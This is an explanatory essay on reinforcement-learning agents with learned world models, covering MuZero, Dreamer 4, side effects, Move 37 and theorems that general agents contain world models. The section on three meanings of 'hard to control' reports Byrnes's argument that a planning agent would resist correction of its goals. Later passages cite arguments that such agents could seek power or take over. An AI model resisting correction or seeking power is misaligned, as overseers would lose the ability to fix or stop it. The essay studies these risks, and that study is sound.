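# Why reward-trained agents that build internal world models can be hard to control and produce unexpected actions

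## Reward, world models and the argument in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings and acts on them, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its rewards go up. Nobody shows the agent the right action, as they would in supervised learning, where a program studies examples that include the correct answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build strong game players and robot controllers, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use it in the later stages of training.

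Some agents also learn to predict the effects of their actions. Such an agent can compare several courses of action before taking any of them, which makes it more capable. But the designers choose only the reward and the training, while the agent works out the actions, so it may find some that the designers never considered and would have ruled out. Whether this concern is sound depends on several separate claims, which require a few terms to state.

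### The loop and its vocabulary

A robot trained by reward to carry parcels around a warehouse works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation (a camera image, its battery level), chooses an action (drive, turn, lift) and gets a reward, say 10 points for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The action changes the warehouse, and the robot observes again. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: the possible states of the environment, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real agents seldom see the whole state, since a camera does not show what is behind a shelf. *An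 Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore uses a version in which the agent can rely only on its own history of observations and actions.

The policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. Formally, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy can be a small table or a very large neural network.

An agent that always took the biggest immediate reward would do badly at most tasks, so training aims at the return, the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

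return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between two parcels. The small one gives 5 points now and nothing afterwards. The large one gives 10 points, but only after two steps of driving that earn no reward. With γ = 0.9, the small parcel has a return of 5 and the large one a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot does better to choose the large one. If γ drops to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the large parcel's return falls to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and the robot does better to choose the small one.

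The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Chen and colleagues explain it as proportional to the number of steps over which a reward loses half its value, which is about 7 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb, and at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter count, the number of steps after which all later rewards together can change the return by no more than a chosen tolerance. For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible return, this count is 44 steps rather than 10, so a designer who assumes the agent looks ten steps ahead may be underestimating it.

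The value of a state is the expected return from there if the agent keeps to its policy. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that the value now equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. On the robot's drive to the large parcel, the value is 10 at the step where it collects the points, 0.9 × 10 = 9 one step earlier, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at the start. The reward at the end of the route therefore raises the value of the steps that lead there. The theory defines these values exactly, but a working agent has only an estimate learned from experience, called its value function, and acts on that. The reward comes from outside the agent, while training builds the value function inside it, and the two can be inconsistent.

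### Training with and without a world model

Model-free training learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. If the left-hand aisle has usually led to points, the robot learns to rate "turn left" highly, but the method doesn't require it to represent what is down that aisle. Model-based training adds a world model, an explicit predictor of the environment, and uses its predictions to choose or improve actions.

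In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, described a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Many world models also predict the reward. A policy, by contrast, takes in a state and outputs an action. An agent can use a world model to look many steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. Choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences in this way is called planning. The prediction need not be a picture of the future. In his lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), LeCun recommends predicting an abstract summary that leaves out irrelevant and unpredictable detail.

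People use "world model" more loosely than this definition suggests. Zhu finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adopts a broad meaning that covers any learned representation of how an environment is built or behaves. The narrow meaning is more useful for questions of control, because an agent can only plan with a predictor whose output depends on the action it chooses.

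In Zhu's account, one log of a robot's driving can train both a policy and a world model. The policy learns from examples of the form "history, task, action taken", and the world model from "history, action taken, next observation". The world model's examples can omit the task because how a parcel falls doesn't depend on why somebody dropped it. A world model therefore encodes no preference for any outcome, and the same model of a warehouse would serve a robot rewarded for delivering parcels or one rewarded for crushing them.

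This neutrality is part of the commercial appeal. As Chen and colleagues note, a learned model can often serve new tasks without further interaction with the environment. Model-based methods also make better use of scarce data. Theorists have proved that they can reach the best possible data efficiency whether the agent learns from a simulator it can query at will, from live interaction or from a fixed log. Standard forms of Q-learning, a classic model-free method, fall short of this in some regimes. These proofs concern environments with a finite list of states, so they are only suggestive for large neural networks. Model-free methods, for their part, use less memory and computation. After estimating the model, a model-based algorithm typically optimises against it *as if it were accurate*, which matters a good deal for control.

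"Model-free" describes the training method, so a network trained this way may still contain a world model. Zhu points out that a good policy may implicitly capture how its environment works, and there is a theorem that agents competent enough at many long tasks must do so. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes writes that foresighted planning certainly happens in the model-based agents he has in mind, because people designed it in, while in a model-free agent it may or may not emerge, depending on details of the network.

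### The argument

With these terms the argument takes five steps.

1. Designers set a reward, not the actions that earn it.
2. The agent learns how its environment works.
3. It picks actions by their predicted results.
4. The reward, the world model and the learned goal can each differ from what the designers intended.
5. So some of the actions it picks will surprise the designers, and some will be hard to prevent or undo.

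Step 1 is close to a definition of reinforcement learning, but it leaves out some of the designers' influence. They also choose the training environment, the discount factor and the available actions, which limit what the agent can do.

Steps 2 and 3 hold by construction for a model-based agent that plans. Byrnes describes such an agent in nearly the same terms, as one that learns a predictive model of itself and its world, learns to predict its rewards, and takes the actions that those predictions favour. How accurate the model becomes and how far ahead the agent plans have to be measured. For a model-free agent, both steps are empirical claims.

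Step 4 covers three gaps, each with its own causes. First, the reward can differ from what the designers intended, as when the designers of the warehouse robot reward deliveries but forget to penalize breakages. Zhu takes the reward as given for simplicity, but concedes that designing one is an engineering problem, since a robot's reward may have to combine success, speed, energy use and safety. Second, the world model can be inaccurate. If the robot has only ever driven on dry floors, it may predict the usual braking distance on a wet one. Third, the learned goal can differ from what the reward specifies. If every parcel in training went to the loading dock, the robot may have learned to take parcels to the dock, and it will keep doing so when the addresses change, even though the reward for correct delivery had no flaws.

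These gaps can clearly open. The argument depends mostly on evidence about how often they open, how wide they get, whether more training closes them, and whether an agent that searches for high predicted reward tends to steer into them.

The gap between goal and reward also depends on what the agent is assumed to know about the reward function. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows it fully, which simplifies the mathematics, though they say this assumption can often be relaxed. Byrnes assumes that the agent cannot query the reward function and learns about it only from the rewards it happens to receive. Such an agent has to guess from past cases what will be rewarded, and Byrnes concludes that a planning agent generally pursues some goal, but that this goal is generally not "maximize the reward signal". Byrnes's assumption looks more realistic for an agent that learns from human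 approval or from scores on a limited set of tasks.

The earlier steps support one of step 5's two conclusions better than the other. It follows fairly easily that the agent's actions can be surprising, though a surprise may be welcome, such as a shorter route through the warehouse. The conclusion that the actions are hard to prevent or undo requires a further premise, for example that the damage is irreversible, that the designers cannot find or repair the fault, or that the agent acts to prevent correction.

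### Three meanings of "hard to control"

Much disagreement about such agents comes from running together three different complaints.

An agent is hard to *predict* when its designers cannot tell in advance which actions it will take. A strong chess program is like this, because anyone who could foresee all its moves could play as well as it does. It is still easy to control in other respects, because its designers can state its purpose in one line and its operator can switch it off.

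An agent is hard to *specify* when its designers cannot write a reward that expresses what they mean. Its behaviour may still be predictable. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces will capture them even when doing so loses the game, and a careful reader of the reward could have predicted this.

An agent is hard to *correct* when its designers have seen the fault and still can't stop the behaviour or train it away. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes argues that engineers may be able to reproduce a failure without knowing how to fix its cause. He also reasons that an agent that plans, and understands that training can rewrite its goals, will by default have a motive to interfere, because with new goals it would no longer bring about what it now aims for. He allows that an agent could instead come to favour being corrected, a property called corrigibility. He supports these claims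 by argument and by analogy with people, who protect some of their own attachments from change, not by experiment.

The discount factor affects this kind of resistance. Suppose that a correction would start to reduce the agent's reward a thousand steps from now. At γ = 0.999, that first loss still has about 37% of its full weight, but at γ = 0.9 its weight is practically zero, and an agent that really did plan by its discounted return would have no reason to try to prevent it. However, a short horizon does not fix a reward that was wrong to begin with.

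### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Besides Byrnes, the argument's advocates include Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, who argue that future systems trained like today's most capable models could learn misaligned goals and seek power to achieve them. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also supports the argument, listing six assumptions under which a sufficiently advanced long-term planner in an unknown environment would kill everyone. LeCun is the most prominent doubter.

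LeCun worries instead about agents that can't predict the outcomes of their actions. In the Brown lecture he said that almost none of the present systems that take actions can do this, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". His claim about present systems is disputed. Zhu thinks it plausible that language models have picked up implicit world models from text full of events and their consequences. LeCun's remedy is to give agents explicit world models and have them search for actions that complete a task, subject to "guardrail" objectives that penalise unsafe predicted states. He also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, an engineering method in which the system plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. He would keep reinforcement learning only for adjusting the world model, or the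 component that judges outcomes, when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. AMI Labs describes the systems it is building as "controllable and safe", but this is a statement of aims by a company with a product to develop, not yet a finding.

LeCun thus accepts steps 2 and 3 and wants more of both. His design drops much of step 1, because people would write the objectives directly and the agent would consult them whenever it plans, leaving less room for a learned goal to drift from the intended one. The other two gaps in step 4 remain. People still have to write objectives and guardrails that correctly express what they want, and a guardrail that checks *predicted* states will allow a harmful action whenever the world model wrongly predicts a harmless result.

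## How planning with a learned model leads to actions nobody specified

An agent can use its world model to search through predicted futures each time it has to act, as MuZero does. It can also practise inside the model beforehand and later act on what it learned, as the Dreamer agents do. Zhu describes both uses, and both examples are well documented.

### Searching before each move

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by looking ahead with a perfect simulator of the game. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn a substitute for the simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which they trained together:

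- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the situation.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (how likely the agent is to choose each action there) and a value (the return to expect from there).

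Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. From the current situation, it follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches one it has not yet tried. The dynamics function predicts the result of that action, and the prediction function estimates how good the result is. MuZero then uses this estimate to update the average return of every action on the path. It ran 800 of these passes, called simulations, per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then chose its real move based on how often the search had visited each option.

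At every fork in the tree, the search follows the action *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return the search has found so far for action *a*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the prediction function assigns to *a*. N is the number of times the search has already chosen an action at this point, and N(a) is the number of times it chose *a*. The factor c starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. The first term favours actions that have led to high returns in simulation, and the second favours actions with a high P(a) that the search has rarely chosen.

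MuZero received no strategy, and its only information about the rules was a list of the legal moves in the current position. It still matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

The habit term limits how far a single plan can stray. Suppose that P(a) is 1% for some untried action, and that the favourite has the top value of 1 while untried actions count as 0. By the formula, the search first looks at the unlikely action after several thousand simulations, and MuZero stops at 800. (During training, random noise gives unlikely actions more of a chance.)

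In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested trained agents without this restraint. The search treated all actions as equally likely at the outset and scored positions by random play inside the model instead of by the value function. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, because the learned model is least accurate about actions the agent rarely takes. This kind of planner is therefore less able to find new behavior than the word "planning" suggests. But training also teaches the policy to imitate the search's choices, so a small discovery in one search guides later searches. Over a million training steps, these discoveries can add up to behavior very different from the agent's original behavior.

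### What the model can leave out

To train MuZero, DeepMind ran the model forward five steps using the actions from a stretch of recorded play, then compared its predictions with the rewards that followed, the return, and the choices the search had made. The only other term in the training objective was a standard penalty on large network weights. The hidden state did not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the agent is free to invent whatever internal version of the game makes its plans most accurate.

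The theory behind such models is value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both yield the same Bellman updates, which add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. For example, one model of a garden might include a flowerbed, while another has bare soil in its place. If no reward depends on flowers and the soil is equally easy to cross, both models give the same result for every route, so training does not favor the one with flowers.

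Grimm and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an agent with limited capacity shouldn't waste it on irrelevant detail. But "irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the reward as the designers wrote it, so the model may drop things that people care about but forgot to reward. It may also keep them, because training doesn't penalise extra information. Dropping them would matter for LeCun's guardrails, which penalise unsafe predicted states, because a guardrail can't protect flowers that the predicted state leaves out.

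A fuller model would not by itself make the agent more considerate. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of MuZero that was also trained to predict observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change qualitatively. The agent still chose actions by predicted reward and value, so the additional knowledge affected its choices only when it changed those predictions.

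### Practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents learn mainly by predicting what they will observe, whether or not it bears on the reward. Their best-known test is obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, a video game set in a large, randomly generated world. The player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine better materials and dig up the diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the first algorithm to do this from scratch without human data. That version of Dreamer still played the real game while it learned.

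In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 in three phases without letting it play the real game. They gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

1. A tokenizer learned to compress each video frame into a short code and to rebuild the picture from it. A dynamics model then learned to predict the next code from the earlier codes and the action.
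2. The network gained two more outputs. The policy predicted which action a human player would take next, and the reward model predicted whether the current task, such as "mine iron", had just succeeded.
3. The policy then practised. The dynamics model, now frozen, generated the results of each action, the reward model scored them, and a value function estimated the rewards still to come. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function had estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse.

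In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for diamonds, 29% of the time and got a diamond 0.7% of the time. The best competing agent, which only copied human play, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. After practice, Dreamer 4 was also better and faster than its earlier version, which copied human play. This improvement came entirely from imagined experience. The agent learned ways of acting that no one had shown it or described, and they were better than what it had learned from the demonstrations.

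People still specified a good deal of what Dreamer 4 did. During the tests, a fixed series of prompts led the agent from one intermediate task to the next. Its discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds at Minecraft's 20 actions per second. The agent worked out how to do each task over a span of seconds, while its designers set the order of tasks over the hour. A penalty during practice also kept its policy close to the behaviour it had copied from people. Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that practice inside a model can produce actions nobody specified, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would devise an entire strategy nobody specified.

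There are practical reasons to expect more training of this kind. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that where real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous, agents should do most of their learning inside world models and act in the real world mainly to collect data and check results. An agent learning to use a computer could then make its mistakes in a simulated bank account instead of a real one. Yang adds that developers can test agents cheaply in the model before release. But an agent trained this way may fully develop a habit before anyone has seen it in the real world.

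### A delivery robot finds a gate

An example shows how a planner can change its behaviour while its reward stays the same. A robot carries parcels across a courtyard and receives +10 on arrival and −1 for every step. For simplicity, its discount factor is 1, so later rewards count in full. Its designers expect it to use the corridor around the edge. A shorter route crosses a flowerbed, and an even shorter one goes through a gate that has always been shut.

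| Route | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Flowerbed | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Gate | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

A robot that plans with an accurate model compares the two routes the model represents as open and chooses the one across the flowerbed. Its camera then records a gardener pushing the gate open. The model now predicts that pushing the gate leads to the other side, so the robot goes through the gate on its next delivery. The new prediction changes the robot's route even though its reward and goal stay the same.

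A model-free robot has only its estimates of how well each action has worked out, and seeing the gardener doesn't change them, so it has to try the route itself. If it moves in a random one of four directions on one step in ten, and none of the three moves through the gate is its current favourite, the chance of making all three in a row is (0.1 × 0.25)³, or 1 in 64,000. The simplest form of Q-learning then passes the value of the reward back only one move per successful trip. With full-sized updates, the last move rises to a value of 9 on the first success, the middle move to 8 on the second and the opening move to 7 on the third, when it beats the flowerbed's 5. Practical model-free methods explore better and learn faster, but they still need experience of the new route. A supervisor who watches the robot fumble at the gate for weeks has time to object, while the planner may give no such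 warning.

The robot in the example is an ideal planner, and real systems fall short of it in different ways. MuZero learns from sequences of its own actions, so it would probably need several trips through the gate before its policy gave that route enough weight for the search to consider it. A Dreamer-style agent would need no further real trips, but its policy would change only after training in the updated model.

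An agent could realistically learn about the gate by watching. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4 on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but gave it the players' actions for only one of them. They tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two. On a scale where 0% means training without action labels and 100% means training with all of them, its predictions reached 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another. The model could largely predict what the controls would do in worlds where its training data included video but no actions.

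### Side effects

The trampled flowers are a side effect, harm to something that the reward does not account for. The reward subtracts one point for each step and nothing for trampled flowers, so the robot will trample any number of them to save a single step.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asserts that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects. But a planner picks the path with the highest return, not a random one, so the danger depends more on whether efficient paths tend to be harmful than on how many unsafe paths exist. There is some reason to fear that they are, since being careful takes time and many valuable things are protected only by a shared understanding that people walk around them. Efficient paths can also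 do less damage, though, as when the shortest way through a garden is through the gate and avoids the flowers.

The designers could add a penalty for stepping on the flowerbed. It would have to exceed 3 points, the difference between the two routes, to make the corridor preferable. With a penalty of 4, the flowerbed route is worth 1 and the robot takes the corridor, until it learns about the gate. If the gate keeps sheep in and the robot leaves it open, the flowerbed penalty doesn't prevent that harm, and the designers need another penalty of more than 5 points. Each penalty deals with a harm that somebody anticipated, but a better world model gives the robot more routes to choose from, including ones that nobody considered when setting the penalties.

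### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The gate surprised the designers because they didn't know it opened. Anyone who knew this could have counted the steps and predicted the robot's route exactly. But with a strong planner in a complicated setting, an observer may know every relevant rule and still be unable to predict the planner's next action.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the difficulty with the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only look for the best move he can find himself, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player therefore helps him predict the likely winner but not individual moves.

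Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. The observer becomes less sure of the agent's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee every move because it played better than they did, but they knew it would steer towards a win.

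The article uses a thought experiment to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from randomness. Deep Blue's human opponent estimates the probability of each legal move, and a second program, "RandomBlue", picks moves at random with those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. But a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so the opponent can expect to win sooner, while a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than anything the opponent saw, so the opponent's chances are worse than they seemed.

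This confidence applies only to the outcome the agent is pursuing. Someone who knows that the delivery robot plans well, and sees it set off in an odd direction, has reason to expect the parcel early but has learned nothing about the flowers or the sheep. The inference also depends on knowing the agent's goal, at least roughly, and on the agent being competent in that situation. Arbital adds that Vingean uncertainty can disappear in very simple, closed settings where people already know the best play.

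Yampolskiy turns the idea into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. At most, this proves that nobody can predict *all* of such a system's decisions unaided. A beginner can often foresee a stronger player's forced recapture in chess, and anyone with a copy of a program can find its next move by running it first. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-chance prediction is possible, and quotes critics who go further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that knowing a superintelligence's values would tell us a great deal about the world it would create. Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics exclude some outcomes however clever the agent is.

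The paper nevertheless concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it is unpredictable. That follows only if safety requires foreseeing each action. The courtyard's owner can lock the gate without knowing which route the robot would otherwise have chosen. Knowing which actions to block is harder. On this point, Yampolskiy cites a useful observation from Arbital that a system need not be smarter than people overall to surprise them. It may only be searching among options that people find hard to explore.

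### Move 37

The most famous surprise by a planning program came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) says that professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, as saying that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations, which means the program chose the move despite estimating that almost no human would play it.

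The commentators had interpreted the move as if RandomBlue had played it. Lee came to see it differently, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Move 37 is weaker evidence about learned world models than its fame suggests, because AlphaGo's engineers gave it the rules of Go instead of having it learn them. AlphaGo also studied thousands of human games before playing against itself. A policy network proposed moves, a value network predicted the winner, and a search compared the possibilities. A chart by Google DeepMind (2020) lists human data, domain knowledge and known rules among AlphaGo's inputs, and none of them among MuZero's. Move 37 shows that search combined with learned judgement can find good actions that experts dismiss. MuZero's later results make it likely that a learned model can support the same kind of discovery, at least in a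 game with fixed rules and unlimited practice.

People remember AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol because it worked, and we can't tell from one move how often surprising moves are good. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Google rated as equally improbable, helped him to his only win of the match.

An unexpected action is not necessarily harmful. Move 37 could hardly have hurt anyone, because a Go program can only place stones on a board, and its designers only wanted it to win. If the move had been bad, AlphaGo would have lost, and its reward would have reflected the loss. Harm can also be predictable. In the courtyard, anyone with a map and a copy of the reward could have predicted that the robot would trample the flowers. Nobody expected it to use the gate, but that route spares the flowers and is harmless if there are no sheep behind the gate. If there are sheep, they will escape,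 but the robot will lose no reward, and its record will show only a parcel delivered in three steps.

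## Whether agents trained without a world model build one anyway

MuZero and the Dreamer agents have world models because their designers built them in. Many reward-trained agents have no such component. If nothing inside them predicts the results of actions, steps 2 and 3 of the argument don't apply to them, and a designer worried about unexpected plans could train that kind of agent instead.

### The world as its own model

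The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for doing without a model in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind summarise his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without any explicit representation of the world. For example, a robot can look at a gate to see whether it is open, whereas a stored map may be out of date. Richens and colleagues accept that later progress has largely supported Brooks, since model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks.

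But looking only shows the robot whether the gate is open now, not whether it would open if pushed. At a fork in the path, the robot has to choose a route before it can see the gate. If it keeps choosing well on many different errands, something in it must reflect how likely the gate is to open. Richens and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy involves no randomness. The agent receives a goal rather than a reward, and its actions depend on that goal and on what has happened so far.

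The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, and the goal depth, n, is the number of simple goals in the chain. A goal can also give the agent a choice of chains. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, by a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. Goal depth differs from the effective horizon because "eventually" sets no deadline, and late success counts as much as early success.

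Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate, δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. The agent must meet this bound on every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

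Given all this, we can estimate every transition probability from the agent's policy. A full set of these estimates is a world model in the narrow sense, because we can use it to plan.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof is a recipe for extracting the estimates by questioning the agent. Suppose that the courtyard gate opens on 70% of pushes and swings shut again afterwards. An investigator who doesn't know this figure offers the delivery robot a choice of two goals:

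- flash a light, then push the gate ten times and have it open at most k times
- sound the horn, then push the gate ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so it can only choose one goal or the other, and its first action shows which it chose. When k is 0, the horn goal is almost certain to succeed. At k = 6, the chance of more than six openings is still 65%, so a perfect robot still sounds the horn. At k = 7, the chance of more than seven is only 38%, so the robot switches to the light. Because it switched at 7 out of 10, the investigator estimates the gate's probability of opening at 0.7.

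A worse robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because any other switching point would give it less than half the best available chance on at least one question. More pushes make the test stricter. In 1,000 pushes, the chance of more than 750 openings is below one in a thousand, so even a robot that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate can't bet on that outcome.

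The investigator then repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two links to the chain (return to the gate and push, then see the required result), so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. The largest possible errors for an event with a true probability of 50% are as follows, in percentage points.

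| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 | 32 | 71 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

The maximum error of 71 points is uninformative, since no estimate of a 50% chance can be off by more than 50 points. But the errors in every column shrink as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate world model in its policy if it keeps some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on deep enough goals.

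The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be wrong by 1.5 percentage points, more than the probability itself, so its policy might treat the event as impossible. Reducing the error to half a percentage point takes a depth of about 880. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn every improbable transition. This matters for control because many accidents are improbable transitions.

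### When no model is needed

The formula gives no guarantee at depth 1, because it divides by zero there. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be perfect without a world model. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If two buttons open a door equally often, pressing either is optimal whether they work 1% of the time or 99%, so an observer can't infer that probability from the agent's choice.

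So Brooks's view still holds for agents with purely immediate goals. This gives some support for short-horizon training as a safety measure, but the theorem shows only that such an agent doesn't need a model, and it may still build one.

An agent with a single fixed reward may also be able to do without a world model. The method for recovering a model from an agent involves giving it one goal after another, and a robot that only delivers parcels has no other goals to test. Richens and colleagues say that recovering the full set of probabilities requires the agent's policy for several goals. Their theorem leaves open whether a specialist needs a model.

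### Testing the recipe

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the recipe in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. None of the agents met the theorem's conditions, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The recipe still worked well on average. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000.

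However, these agents were model-based, meaning each had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The recipe had no access to that model. The test is therefore good evidence that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices even when the agent is far from perfect, but it is not evidence that model-free training produces a model.

### Encoded and used

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model. The agent may not use that model for planning or anything else. For example, an enormous table could list the right first action for every possible goal. The investigator could query the table as he queried the robot and get the same probabilities, even though nothing in the table predicts anything. The version published in conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is a safer verb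 than "need", which suggests that the agent consults the model.

A table that size is impractical for a real agent, which has to fit its policy into a limited network. A compact predictor would be one efficient way to do that, which is a reason to expect real agents to use their world models, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. For general agents, the theorem supports step 2 of the argument, that the agent learns how its environment works. Step 3, that the agent picks actions by their predicted results, needs other evidence.

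### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes its environment and that its policy has no randomness, which rules out most practical agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the policy is random, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent allowed to do half as well as possible could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser, so for the 50% event, with 50 pushes and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 7.5 percentage points to about 12.

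Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the policy isn't random. The original goals cover every order in which the gate could open a given number of times, while the new ones only compare two streaks. A perfect robot would bet on three openings in a row (34%) over one refusal (30%), but on one refusal over four openings in a row (24%). These two choices place the gate's probability of opening between 68% and 72%. An agent can therefore be much less general than the first theorem required and still have a policy that reveals a model.

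The result on hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to imply that a blind agent must know its surroundings. This happens because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. With no deadline, it can do as well as possible by picking the right first action and then wandering at random. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to its own observations need not know the underlying world. Designers usually reward what they can observe, so the second caveat applies to many practical cases.

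### Accurate in places

The requirement of some competence at *every* goal up to depth n is also hard to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and the goal, without randomness, cannot keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one link of a chain does only 37% as well as possible on a goal that repeats the link 100 times.

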